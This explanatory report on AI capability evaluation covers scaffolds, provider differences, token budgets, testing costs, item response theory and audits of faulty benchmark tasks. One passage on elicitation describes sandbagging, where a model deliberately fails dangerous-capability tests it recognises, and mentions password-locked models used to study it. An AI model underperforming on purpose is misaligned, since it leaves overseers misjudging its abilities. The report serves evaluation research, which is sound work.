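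A much larger effect appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. With the Standard harness, or scaffold, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and it scored 62.7%. With the Provider Adapter harness, which preserved its earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scored 96.7% on the adapter even with reasoning effort set to none. Nearly all of its failures with the Standard harness therefore came from that harness's limits on what it could remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already made a similar claim about the earlier GPT-5.6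 Sol.

Many people then compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Epoch AI suggests using one standard scaffold to compare models, and using leading products to find out what the best systems can do. For the firm buying a model for its programmers, the most useful scaffold is the one they will use.

### Differences between providers

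Evaluators usually access an open model through one of the many providers that host it on their servers. Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and changed only the provider. GLM-4.6 scored around 80% with some providers and below 40% with others, according to the chart described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Changing the prompt and temperature had a much smaller effect. In a separate test of those changes on the same questions, a model's scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could have been chance.

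Some providers rejected requests because there were too many, while others returned empty answers or cut answers off below the advertised length. One service did not receive the correct setting for reasoning effort, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and then marked any remaining error as a wrong answer, which it normally avoids in its published scores. The lowest results therefore include many questions that the model never had a proper chance to answer.

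Epoch AI found that providers served newer models worse than established ones, so early tests of a new model are especially likely to understate its capabilities. The network advises evaluators to compare their results on the exploratory tasks with the developer's published scores. Five tasks might be enough to reveal empty answers but not a ten-point shortfall, so it is worth comparing results on a larger set as well.

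### When the budget runs out

Evaluators often limit a run by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In March 2026 UK AISI and the security company Irregular tested agents on private cybersecurity tasks with much larger limits than usual. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of UK AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubled. Raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million therefore improves the success rate about as much as raising it from 1 million to 5 million, but uses ten times as many extra tokens.

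The effect of raising the limit depends heavily on the battery. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks, with five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. Models could submit answers repeatedly, and in one condition they were told whether each answer was right. When a conversation grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The table shows the average gain from raising the limit above what published evaluations typically use.

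| Benchmark | Typical limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
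| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the two software benchmarks are small partly because the original token limits were already high. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a gain of about 25% on the same benchmarks when starting from a limit of only 1 million tokens. On HealthBench, a limit 600 times higher made almost no difference. More tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program.

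These gains are less certain than they look, because the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and the models varied widely. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a run as a success if any submission was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when models were told whether their answers were right and 8.3 when they weren't. Someone who uses a model to answer a question usually has no answer key, so the smaller gain is more relevant to them. Even that gain assumes they can recognise the right submission.

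Token limits affect long tasks most. UK AISI estimates that The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a computer network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens. On shorter cybersecurity tasks, UK AISI estimated the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. For the best current models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this length from about 2 hours to 14.

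Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed token limit underestimates their capabilities by more than it does those of older models. For models released over the past year, UK AISI estimated about 60% faster progress at the higher limit than at the lower one. An observer who tested every model at the lower limit would have underestimated the trend, even though the conditions were the same for all of them.

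Testing at several budget limits shows whether the budget is holding a model back. If the score is still rising at the highest limit, it is only a lower bound on what the model can do. The example team could start by rerunning the 20 unfinished tasks with $8 each. If the model still solved none of them, the budget would be a less likely explanation for the failures, although a score that stays flat as the budget grows under one scaffold can still rise under another.

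### Can failures set an upper limit on ability?

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a failed task can't show that a model lacks an ability. Evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited a model's full ability, and further training or a better scaffold may turn failures into passes. In one cybersecurity test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a common type. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on its first attempt and all of them when given several attempts. A model might also have most of the skills a dangerous task requires and learn the missing one from information it finds while working.

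A model may also fail a task on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model could do this when it recognises a test of dangerous abilities. Training it on correct solutions might reveal the hidden ability, but only where people have such solutions. Even without intending to deceive, a model may behave differently when something in the task suggests a test. The network asks evaluators to report any remarks that show such awareness, but a model can be aware of a test without mentioning it. METR suggests that evaluators check their own methods on a "password-locked" model, which researchers have trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password.

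All this rules out a claim that a model could never do something under any conditions, but most decisions need only a narrower claim. An official worried about criminals with $10,000 and ordinary programming skills needs to know what such people could get the model to do, and evaluators with more money and skill can test that. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes using elicitation to relate a model's abilities to the skills and resources of different malicious actors. Barnett and Thiergart accept this reasoning for misuse by people, provided the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They doubt that current evaluations meet this condition, especially when the attackers are states. They also think the narrower claim offers little assurance about a misaligned system acting on its own, which might use abilities no human had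 managed to elicit.

METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a limited claim can support a decision. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes) and judged the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. It based this judgement on the scores, records of the model's reasoning, and OpenAI's statements about matters such as training and elicitation. It also extrapolated the trend aggressively over the next six months, but acknowledged that a breakthrough could invalidate the extrapolation. Outsiders can see which assumptions the conclusion depends on, but have to take some of them on OpenAI's word.

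A limited claim also goes out of date. $10,000 buys longer runs as tokens become cheaper, and someone may publish a better scaffold. If the developer releases the model's weights, or someone steals them, attackers can retrain the model and try any scaffold. The evaluator should therefore state the budget, tools and effort behind the result, and say what changes would require a new test.

Evaluators can also check such a claim. METR recommends asking another team to try to raise the score substantially, and later comparing the original estimate with what the model turned out to do. If a second team spent a month on the example battery and raised the model's score from 60% to 62%, the official would have good reason to trust the first result for attackers with similar resources. If the score rose to 80%, the first team's failures would mostly have reflected its own methods.

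## How can a battery be made affordable?

Careful elicitation, expert grading and large token budgets make a score more trustworthy, but a team that pays for all three may be able to test only a few models. To decide what is worth paying for, the team should first separate one-time costs from those that recur for every model.

### Where the money goes

The example team pays $40,000 once to write and check its 200 tasks. For each model it tests, it pays $800 to run the model on all the tasks and $1,000 to have engineers read 40 of the model's repairs. After 22 models, the team will have spent about as much on testing as on writing and checking the tasks.

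In other batteries, the main cost may be writing the problems or running the models. Epoch AI says that its main cost for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a set of unsolved mathematical problems, is paying mathematicians to write the problems and the programs that check solutions. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom took 68 problems from a public list of 652 open ones, and a computer checks the models' Lean proofs. Most of the expense is running the models. Epoch AI gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, so testing one model can cost $20,400. GPT-6 Astra has the best result so far in these runs, with two problems solved (3%).

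Runs on most agent benchmarks cost less. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used the leaderboard's records to break down the cost of testing one agent, meaning one model in one scaffold.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost per agent | Highest cost per agent | Median cost per task |
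|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (sample) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | $3.26 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing research) | 45 | $66 | $510 | $1.47 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | $0.92 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | $0.85 |
| τ-bench (airline tasks) | 50 | $22 | $180 | $0.44 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | $56 | $276 | $0.18 |

The choice of model affects cost more than the choice of benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a task cost $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 and $32 with Claude Opus 4.1 at high reasoning effort. Spending more didn't reliably improve results. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost of GPT-5, which scored 30%.

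These figures exclude labour. Before Kapoor and colleagues built shared software for the leaderboard, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. At $100 an hour, that week costs about $4,000, enough to run five models on the whole example battery.

Labour is also the main cost of human baselines, which record how people do on the same tasks. Baselines make a score of 60% easier to interpret, and they show that the tasks are possible and how long they take. If each repair takes an engineer an hour, one attempt at every task in the example battery costs $20,000, half the cost of writing the tasks. Trying one task from each program would cost $4,000 and give a rougher but still useful comparison.

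Baselines for long tasks are much more expensive. METR's 2025 research on time horizons drew on more than 800 human attempts, which took about 2,500 hours and would cost $250,000 at $100 an hour. Only a few of METR's longest tasks have measured human times, and METR relies on estimates for the rest. This weakens its results for the strongest models, because short tasks no longer distinguish them.

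Expert grading can also cost more than the runs, at $25 a repair in the example battery against $4 for the run itself.

### Why the best models cost more to test

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

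Both trends can hold at once because better scores require more computation. If prices fall tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much computation, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one did. The estimates are weakest for SWE-bench Verified, where the estimated fall in price is based on 13 data points and the uncertainty range includes no fall at all.

If the cost of running the best model triples each year, a run on the example battery will cost $12 next year and $36 the year after, and a single pass will cost $2,400 and then $7,200. Testing a model only as good as today's best will become cheaper, but a team that plans to keep testing the best models can't assume that falling token prices will reduce its bills. Gundlach and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish what each result cost, which would also help other teams budget.

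### More tasks or more runs?

The example team has run each task once. To get a more precise score, it could run the same tasks again or write new ones.

The score is uncertain for two reasons. The model is more likely to succeed at some tasks than at others, so its score depends on which tasks the team happened to write. Let B be the variance of its chance of success between tasks. The model may also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Let W be the variance between runs of the same task, averaged over all tasks. With n tasks and k runs of each,

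variance of the score = B/n + W/(nk)

Suppose B is 0.16 and W is 0.08. Their sum is 0.24, or 0.6 × 0.4, so running each of 200 tasks once gives the same standard error as before, 3.5 points.

A task costs $200 to write and $4 each time a model attempts it, so the total cost is C = n(200 + 4k). For a fixed budget, n is C/(200 + 4k), and substituting this into the formula gives

variance = (B + W/k)(200 + 4k)/C = (200B + 4W + 4Bk + 200W/k)/C

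In the final expression, only the terms 4Bk and 200W/k depend on k. The first rises with k and the second falls, and their sum is smallest when 4B = 200W/k². Therefore

k = √((W/B)(200/4)) = √(0.5 × 50) = 5

The table shows what the team could have bought with the $40,800 it spent on writing the tasks and running them once.

| Runs per task | Tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 3.5 points |
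| 2 | 196 | 3.2 points |
| 5 | 185 | 3.1 points |
| 10 | 170 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 145 | 3.4 points |

Five runs are best, but two are nearly as good. The team therefore needs only a rough idea of whether results vary more between tasks or between runs, not precise values of B and W.

The calculation assumes that the team tests one model. If it tests ten, another run of a task costs $40 instead of $4, and the best number of runs per task, k, falls to 1.6. With one model, the best k is 1.9 if an engineer grades every attempt and 1.7 if a single run costs $36. Most teams that test many models, or very expensive ones, should run each task once or twice and spend the rest of the budget on more tasks.

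Real batteries show a similar pattern. Terminal-Bench has models attempt each of its 89 command-line tasks five times. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes four runs at each open problem, with a limit of a million output tokens per run, but only one at each of the $300 Erdős problems. On unsolved problems, though, extra runs are mainly meant to find a solution, not to make an average more precise.

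If a team has already written its tasks, repeating them is a good use of a small extra budget. Four more runs of all 200 tasks would cost $3,200 and reduce the standard error to 3.0 points. Spending the same money on about 15 new tasks would reduce it only to 3.3. But even infinitely many runs would leave the B/n term, so the standard error can't fall below √(0.16/200), or 2.8 points, unless the team writes new tasks.

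This limit applies to generalised accuracy. If the team wants to know only how well the model does on these 200 tasks, W is the only variance that matters, and five runs reduce the standard error to 0.9 points. The formulas also don't account for similar tasks being grouped, so a sixth fault from a program already in the battery would add less information than the formulas predict.

### Using a few tasks to estimate the full score

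Another way to save money is to run only some of the tasks and estimate the score on all of them. Most such methods need results from earlier models, which show how hard each task is and which tasks tend to have correlated scores.

Many use item response theory, which psychologists developed for standardised tests. In its simplest form, each model has an ability θ, and each task has two numbers, α and β. The chance that the model passes is

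p = 1 / (1 + e^−(αθ − β))

The model has an even chance of passing when θ equals β/α, the task's difficulty. A larger α means the task separates strong models from weak ones more sharply. For example, two tasks might both have a difficulty of 1. If α is 2 on the first, a model with ability 0 passes it 12% of the time and a model with ability 2 passes it 88% of the time. If α is 0.5 on the second, the same models pass it 38% and 62% of the time, so their results on it are much weaker evidence of which is better.

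A task gives the most information about a model when α is large and the model has an even chance of passing. If the model is almost certain to pass a task, the team can skip it and save the $4.

Researchers had long used item response theory to rank models and study datasets. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used it in *tinyBenchmarks* to estimate a model's full score from a small set of questions. They fitted α and β for every question from the answers of earlier models, allowing for several abilities instead of one. They then sorted the questions into groups with similar values and chose one question to represent each group. A new model answers only these questions, and each counts in proportion to the size of its group.

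The formula can also estimate the missing results. Suppose a model attempts 40 tasks from the example battery and passes 26, or 65%. Its ability can be estimated from those passes and failures, and the formula then gives its chance of passing each of the other 160 tasks. If these chances add up to 94, the estimated score is (26 + 94)/200, or 60%. This is lower than 65% because the 40 tasks were slightly easier than the rest. The best method in *tinyBenchmarks* combines this estimate with the weighted average.

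Maia Polo and colleagues estimated new models' MMLU scores to within about two percentage points on average, using 100 selected questions from the benchmark's 14,000. For a model with a true score of 60%, 100 randomly chosen questions would give an average error of about four points, and matching the accuracy of the selected set would take roughly 400.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, reported smaller errors without item response theory. Their method chooses questions one at a time, preferring those that are strongly related to the total score but weakly related to one another. If two questions involve faults in the same invoicing program and the same models always pass both, the second adds almost no information, so the method would skip it. A regression then predicts the full score from the chosen questions,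 and can use pairs of answers as well as single ones. The method worked well with results from 30 or more earlier models but poorly with results from very few.

This requirement makes such methods a poor investment for a new battery. The example team would have to pay $24,000 to run 30 models on every task. If it could then test each new model on 40 tasks instead of 200, it would save $640 per model, so it would have to test 38 more models to recover its money. The methods make more sense for established benchmarks whose task-by-task results are already public.

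### Choosing tasks during the test

An adaptive test chooses each task based on the model's earlier results. It starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, gives it the task that would be most informative at that level, updates the estimate and repeats. For example, a model that passes a moderately hard task gets a harder one next. *Fluid language model benchmarking* (Hofmann, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced such a method for language models.

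*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) extends the method to safety benchmarks, where scores often bunch near the maximum, so many questions fail to separate models. According to *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Spagliardi and colleagues recovered full rankings of models on safety benchmarks at less than a fifth of the usual cost.

Adaptive tests are less convenient for testing agents. The shared software behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cut testing time from weeks to hours by running hundreds of tasks at once, but an adaptive test needs each result before it can choose the next task. If each run takes an hour, 40 tasks in sequence take 40 hours. Running them in batches of ten would take four hours but lose some of the benefit of adapting. To check the score, an outsider also needs the rule for choosing tasks and the values of α and β.

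A team can also choose which abilities to test. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) used a language model to divide mathematics into ten areas and 78 narrower abilities, such as factoring expressions. The model wrote 8,529 tasks, about 109 per ability, and checked its own solutions.

Their method, ACE, then places the abilities on a map, with similarly described ones close together. After testing a model on a few abilities, ACE predicts its scores on the rest and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It next tests either the ability with the most uncertain score or the one whose result would most reduce uncertainty across the whole map. ACE can wait to generate tasks for an ability until it has chosen to test it, so it can reduce the number of tasks generated as well as the number of test runs.

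These predictions are reliable only if a model does about equally well on abilities with similar descriptions. This is often true, but evaluators may be looking for the exceptions. A model that is good at repairing date errors might fail on leap years, and ACE could skip leap years because its uncertainty about dates was already low. ACE is also of little use for a battery as small as the example, which has only eight kinds of fault and costs $800 to run in full.

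*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) estimates a model's score on a whole benchmark from its scores on others, and uses disagreement between prediction methods as one sign that an estimate is unreliable. These estimates could help a team decide which benchmark to run next, but they can't reveal a strength or weakness that appears only on a benchmark the team skipped.

With any of these methods, if the total score measures the wrong thing, a cheaper subset that reproduces it will too. Ai2's *BenchMIRT*, published in September 2026, addresses this problem by using a version of item response theory with several abilities. Each task then has a separate α for each ability, and αθ becomes a sum such as α₁θ₁ + α₂θ₂.

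Ai2 fitted BenchMIRT to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without using information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. Ai2 identified the two main abilities that emerged as safety and general reasoning. Accuracy on BBQ, the test of social bias, depended much more on reasoning than on safety, as Desai and colleagues had also found. Individual benchmarks also measured a mix of abilities. Results on most of HarmBench, which tests whether models comply with harmful requests, depended on safety, but results on its questions about copyrighted text depended on it much less.

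A team that wanted a short safety test could use such results to pick the questions that depend most on safety. The example team could likewise find tasks that depend more on accounting knowledge than on skill at repair. But it would first need results from many models, and someone would still have to decide what each statistical ability represents.

### Why predictions fail for stronger models

All of these methods learn from earlier models, but evaluators most want to test new ones. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with results from at least 84 models on each. Every method could use 50 questions per new model. In one test, the new models were drawn at random from the same pool as the earlier ones. In the other, the methods learned from the weaker half of the models and predicted the scores of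 the top 30%.

| Method | Average error, similar models | Average error, stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 points | 13.6 points |
| Best *tinyBenchmarks* method | 3.3 points | 4.7 points |
| Random questions with corrected predictions | 3.3 points | 4.0 points |

Regression was among the best methods for similar models but among the worst for stronger ones. Asking more questions barely helped. Even with 200 questions, its error on stronger models averaged 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for a plain random sample.

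The failure occurs because the data come only from weaker models. If no earlier model passed any of the 30 hardest tasks, those tasks have identical results, so the data can't show which of them a stronger model will pass. A regression may also have linked a certain combination of passes to a total score of 50%, because no model in its data scored much higher.

The method in the last row was the only one that beat random sampling on average for stronger models. Like prediction-powered inference, it corrects its predictions with the new model's actual results. The correction keeps the estimate sound when the predictions are poor, but the method reduced the error by only about 13%, about the same as running 65 random questions instead of 50.

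Zhang and colleagues also say that random sampling with twice as many questions beats every other method, even for similar models. Their averages support this for stronger models but not for similar ones. For similar models, 100 random questions gave an error of 3.3 points, while the best method gave an error of 2.7 points with only 50.

A subset of a benchmark's tasks predicts agents' rankings more reliably than their scores. Ndzomga tested a simple rule on eight agent benchmarks, keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents had passed, which removed 44–70% of the tasks. With the best selection method for each test, the rank correlation between the subset and the full benchmark stayed at 0.90 or above. Score predictions got much worse when agents used scaffolds that were missing from the earlier data.

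Even in the hardest test, the subset put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. The other 10% probably had similar scores, and buyers have the most trouble choosing between such agents. The rule also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty, and SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, had only four. As models improve, tasks of medium difficulty become easy, so someone has to run the full battery again to choose new ones. Ndzomga recommends full runs when a benchmark starts, when checking whether the subset still works, and after a major advance in capabilities.

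Subsets therefore suit repeated tests of familiar models, such as those a developer runs every few days during training, when each version closely resembles the last. For a new model that may be the strongest yet, the team should run the whole battery or a plain random sample. If it compares several models on a random sample, all of them should attempt the same one. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) explains that part of the error in a random sample arises because the sample is easier or harder than the full battery, which shifts all the models' scores.

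A team that uses predictions can look for signs that a model doesn't fit them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses person-fit statistics, which flag a model whose results are unlikely for its estimated ability, such as one that passes hard tasks but fails easy ones.

### Spending in stages

A team can avoid many unnecessary runs by spending its budget in stages and stopping when further results are unlikely to change the decision. It should write down its stopping rules before the first run, because otherwise it may keep adding runs until it gets the answer it hoped for.

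The first stage is a pilot, in which the example team could write four programs for $4,000 before it commits to all 40, then run one model five times on each of the 20 tasks for $400. If the model passes most tasks every time or never, B is large and repeated runs are a poor use of money. If it often passes a task on some runs and fails it on others, W is larger and a few repeats will help. The pilot also shows what a run actually costs.

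Someone should read the logs from the pilot before the team pays for more runs. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent a significant amount on τ-bench runs with one scaffold when they discovered that it leaked data to the agent, and they had to exclude the results.

The second stage is a cheap screen. Suppose the firm is now considering ten models. Running them all on the full battery would cost $8,000. For $1,600, the team could instead choose one fault at random from each of the 40 programs and run every model on those 40 tasks. Each score would have a standard error of almost eight points, and the difference between two models' scores would have a standard error of up to 11. The firm could safely drop any model that scored more than 25 points below the leader, but not one that was ten points behind.

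If three models remain, running them on the other 160 tasks costs $1,920. The total for both stages is $3,520, less than half the cost of running every model on all 200 tasks. The final comparison should use only the 160 tasks, because the remaining models probably had some luck on the first 40.

More runs after that are worthwhile only if they could change what the firm does. If one model leads by 20 points, the firm can stop. If two models are within a point of each other, further testing might reverse their order, but the firm would lose little by choosing the wrong one, so it can take the cheaper one.

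A safety threshold can justify more spending. If a model scores 60%, repeating the 200 tasks can't establish that it is below the 65% threshold. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error would be 2.8 points and the 95% interval would reach 65.5%. If the score stayed at 60%, the team would need about 71 new tasks, with five runs of every task, to bring the top of the interval below 65%, which would cost almost $19,000. If adding the safeguards costs less than that, the developer should add them without waiting for a more precise score.

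## How are faulty tasks found?

More runs make a score more precise, but they can't correct a faulty task. If the tests for 20 of the example battery's 200 tasks rejected every valid repair, a model that could fix all 200 faults would score 90% however often the team ran it. Three audits from 2026 found many faulty tasks in well-known batteries. The auditors used different methods to choose which tasks to examine, which affects what their percentages mean.

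### SWE-bench Verified: auditing the failures

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified had already passed a careful review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that in 2024 three experts independently checked each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

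OpenAI looked at 64 runs by o3, one of its older models, and picked out the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every issue they raised. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details that a valid repair did not need. One task asks for a change to pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import it by name, although the task description never mentions it. A model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests can check its solution. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One of these comes from a change to SymPy, a mathematics library, that fixed three bugs.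 The description covers only one of them, and models often fixed that one but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult. The 82 faulty tasks are about 16% of all 500. They have little effect on a weak model's score, because it would probably have failed many of them anyway, but they matter a great deal for high scores. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95 tasks, and as many as 82 of those could be faulty. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score 83.6%, less than three percentage points above the best score at the time.

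OpenAI counted 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 had solved even though they should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning included a reference to the software release that introduced it. The model had apparently learned about the parameter in training. So contamination helps most on faulty tasks, where the description isn't enough, and a gain of a point or two near the ceiling may only reflect more memorization.

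The 16% is probably too low as an estimate of all faults. Checking failed tasks is a good way to find tests that reject valid work, but it would usually miss tests that accept wrong work, because those make a task look easy. Yu and colleagues checked accepted repairs instead and found that 26 of the same 500 tasks had tests that were too weak.

### SWE-bench Pro: a filter and two reviews

In February 2026 OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the battery's 731 public tasks, on which the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

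The audit began with an automatic filter that compared each task's instructions and tests with models' attempts at it. The filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents with access to the software ran tests, read nearby code and studied how models had failed. This access helped them recognise task descriptions that seem vague but are clear to anyone who has read the rest of the program. Several agents investigated each task independently, then a researcher read their summaries and decided whether the task was broken. In this review, 200 tasks were judged to be broken, or 27.4% of the battery.

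In the other review, five software engineers examined each flagged task. They formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before looking at the filter's analysis, which made them less likely to just agree with it. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

Both reviews sorted the faults into four kinds. The first two examples in the table come from SWE-bench Verified, and the other two from an independent audit of SWE-bench Pro.

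| Fault | Example | Usual result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too strict | The pylint tests import a function whose name the model can't know | False fail |
| Description incomplete | The SymPy tests cover three bugs, but the description covers one | False fail |
| Tests too weak | Users should be able to register without an email address, but both tests supply one | False pass |
| Description misleading, or in conflict with the tests | An "is not one of" operator must return true when a value is missing from a list, but the test expects false | False fail |

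The last example arose because the original programmers mistakenly wrote the "is not one of" operator to behave exactly like "is one of", and their tests checked for the wrong behaviour. They later corrected the operator, but SWE-bench Pro used the tests from before the correction.

The engineers and the agents differed most on weak tests, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the battery's tasks and the agents in 4.1%. The engineers were also more likely to find several faults in one task. The rate of broken tasks probably also depends on how serious a fault must be for a task to count as broken. OpenAI reports that "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task, yet the engineers' total was 249, not 286.

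Neither review covered the other 445 tasks. If 5% of those were also broken, the engineers' rate would rise from 34% to 37%, and if 10% were, it would rise to 40%. The filter may well have missed some broken tasks, especially ones with weak tests, because it relied partly on records of failed attempts.

An audit that doesn't depend on a filter supports this suspicion. An independent auditor checked 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks with Claude's help. The day after OpenAI recommended the battery, the auditor warned that it was much worse than SWE-bench Verified. The most common problem was lenient tests, some of which barely checked the requested feature. The auditor guessed that the builders had collected any software change that modified a test, even if the test change had nothing to do with the new feature. In the registration example, the programmers had only adjusted existing tests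 to fit a new format.

The same auditor found long lists of requirements that no test checked. The builders had added these lists to make strict tests fair by giving models details such as function names, but the lists often went much further. A model can ignore half of such a list and still pass, so the score doesn't show how well it follows instructions.

A random sample of 100 tasks gives an unbiased estimate of the share of faulty tasks in the whole battery, though an estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about nine points. A single auditor working with one model is more likely to misjudge a task than five engineers are. OpenAI's reviews are stronger evidence about the tasks they covered, but the random sample is a better guide to the kinds of fault those reviews left out.

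### FrontierMath: auditing everything

FrontierMath has the largest gap between an early error estimate and a later audit. By its launch in November 2024, expert mathematicians had peer-reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Besiroglu and colleagues also arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found that about one problem in 20 needed correction. They considered this comparable to the error rates of other major benchmarks, and promised more expert review and a larger reward programme for reporting errors.

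On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were right, but said it would finish a thorough human review before releasing new scores. A month later it published a corrected version. According to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers and removed five others. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 research-level problems and removed seven others. Altogether, 147 of the 350 problems (42%) had errors.

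The errors were almost as common in Tier 4 (38%) as in the other tiers (43%). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls them "small but critical", and reports that scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar. So the errors had mostly caused false fails and affected models fairly evenly. The old scores were good enough for choosing between models, but considerably understated how much research mathematics the models could do.

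Epoch AI doesn't say in its notices who carried out the human review, or why earlier reviewers missed so many errors. If 42% of the problems were already faulty in 2024, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight. That figure is very rough, because Epoch AI added and changed problems after the first estimate. A reviewer who can't spend hours or days on each problem has to follow the author's solution, and could easily miss a small, plausible error in it.

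Better models have since made independent solutions easy to get. In 2024 the best models solved less than 2% of the problems, so their answers were no use for checking the reference answers. By June 2026 the leading model solved 87% of the corrected problems in the easier tiers. When a model that strong disagrees with a reference answer, an expert has good reason to recheck it.

For example, in January 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded an error in the wording of one of the public sample problems. Several models had given the same answer, 281718171540, which didn't match the reference but was correct for the problem as written. Models that make unrelated mistakes would hardly ever agree on a 12-digit number, so they had either all reasoned correctly or all made the same mistake, and either was a reason to recheck the problem.

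The rates from the three audits don't show which battery is worst. OpenAI examined only selected SWE-bench tasks and looked for faults that made them nearly impossible or their results unreliable, while Epoch AI counted every problem that it corrected or removed. All three audits found many faults in tasks that had already passed expert review. The example team should therefore expect to find faults in its 200 tasks even if a second engineer has approved each one.

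### Reading logs and trying other solutions

The easiest place to start is the logs the team already has. An auditor should look first at tasks where several models fail the same test in the same way. Suppose six models attempt the invoicing task, and five fail because the hidden tests call a function named `apply_refund`, which the program never had. Anyone who reads the error message will suspect the test. If the five had produced five different wrong totals, the task would more likely be sound but hard.

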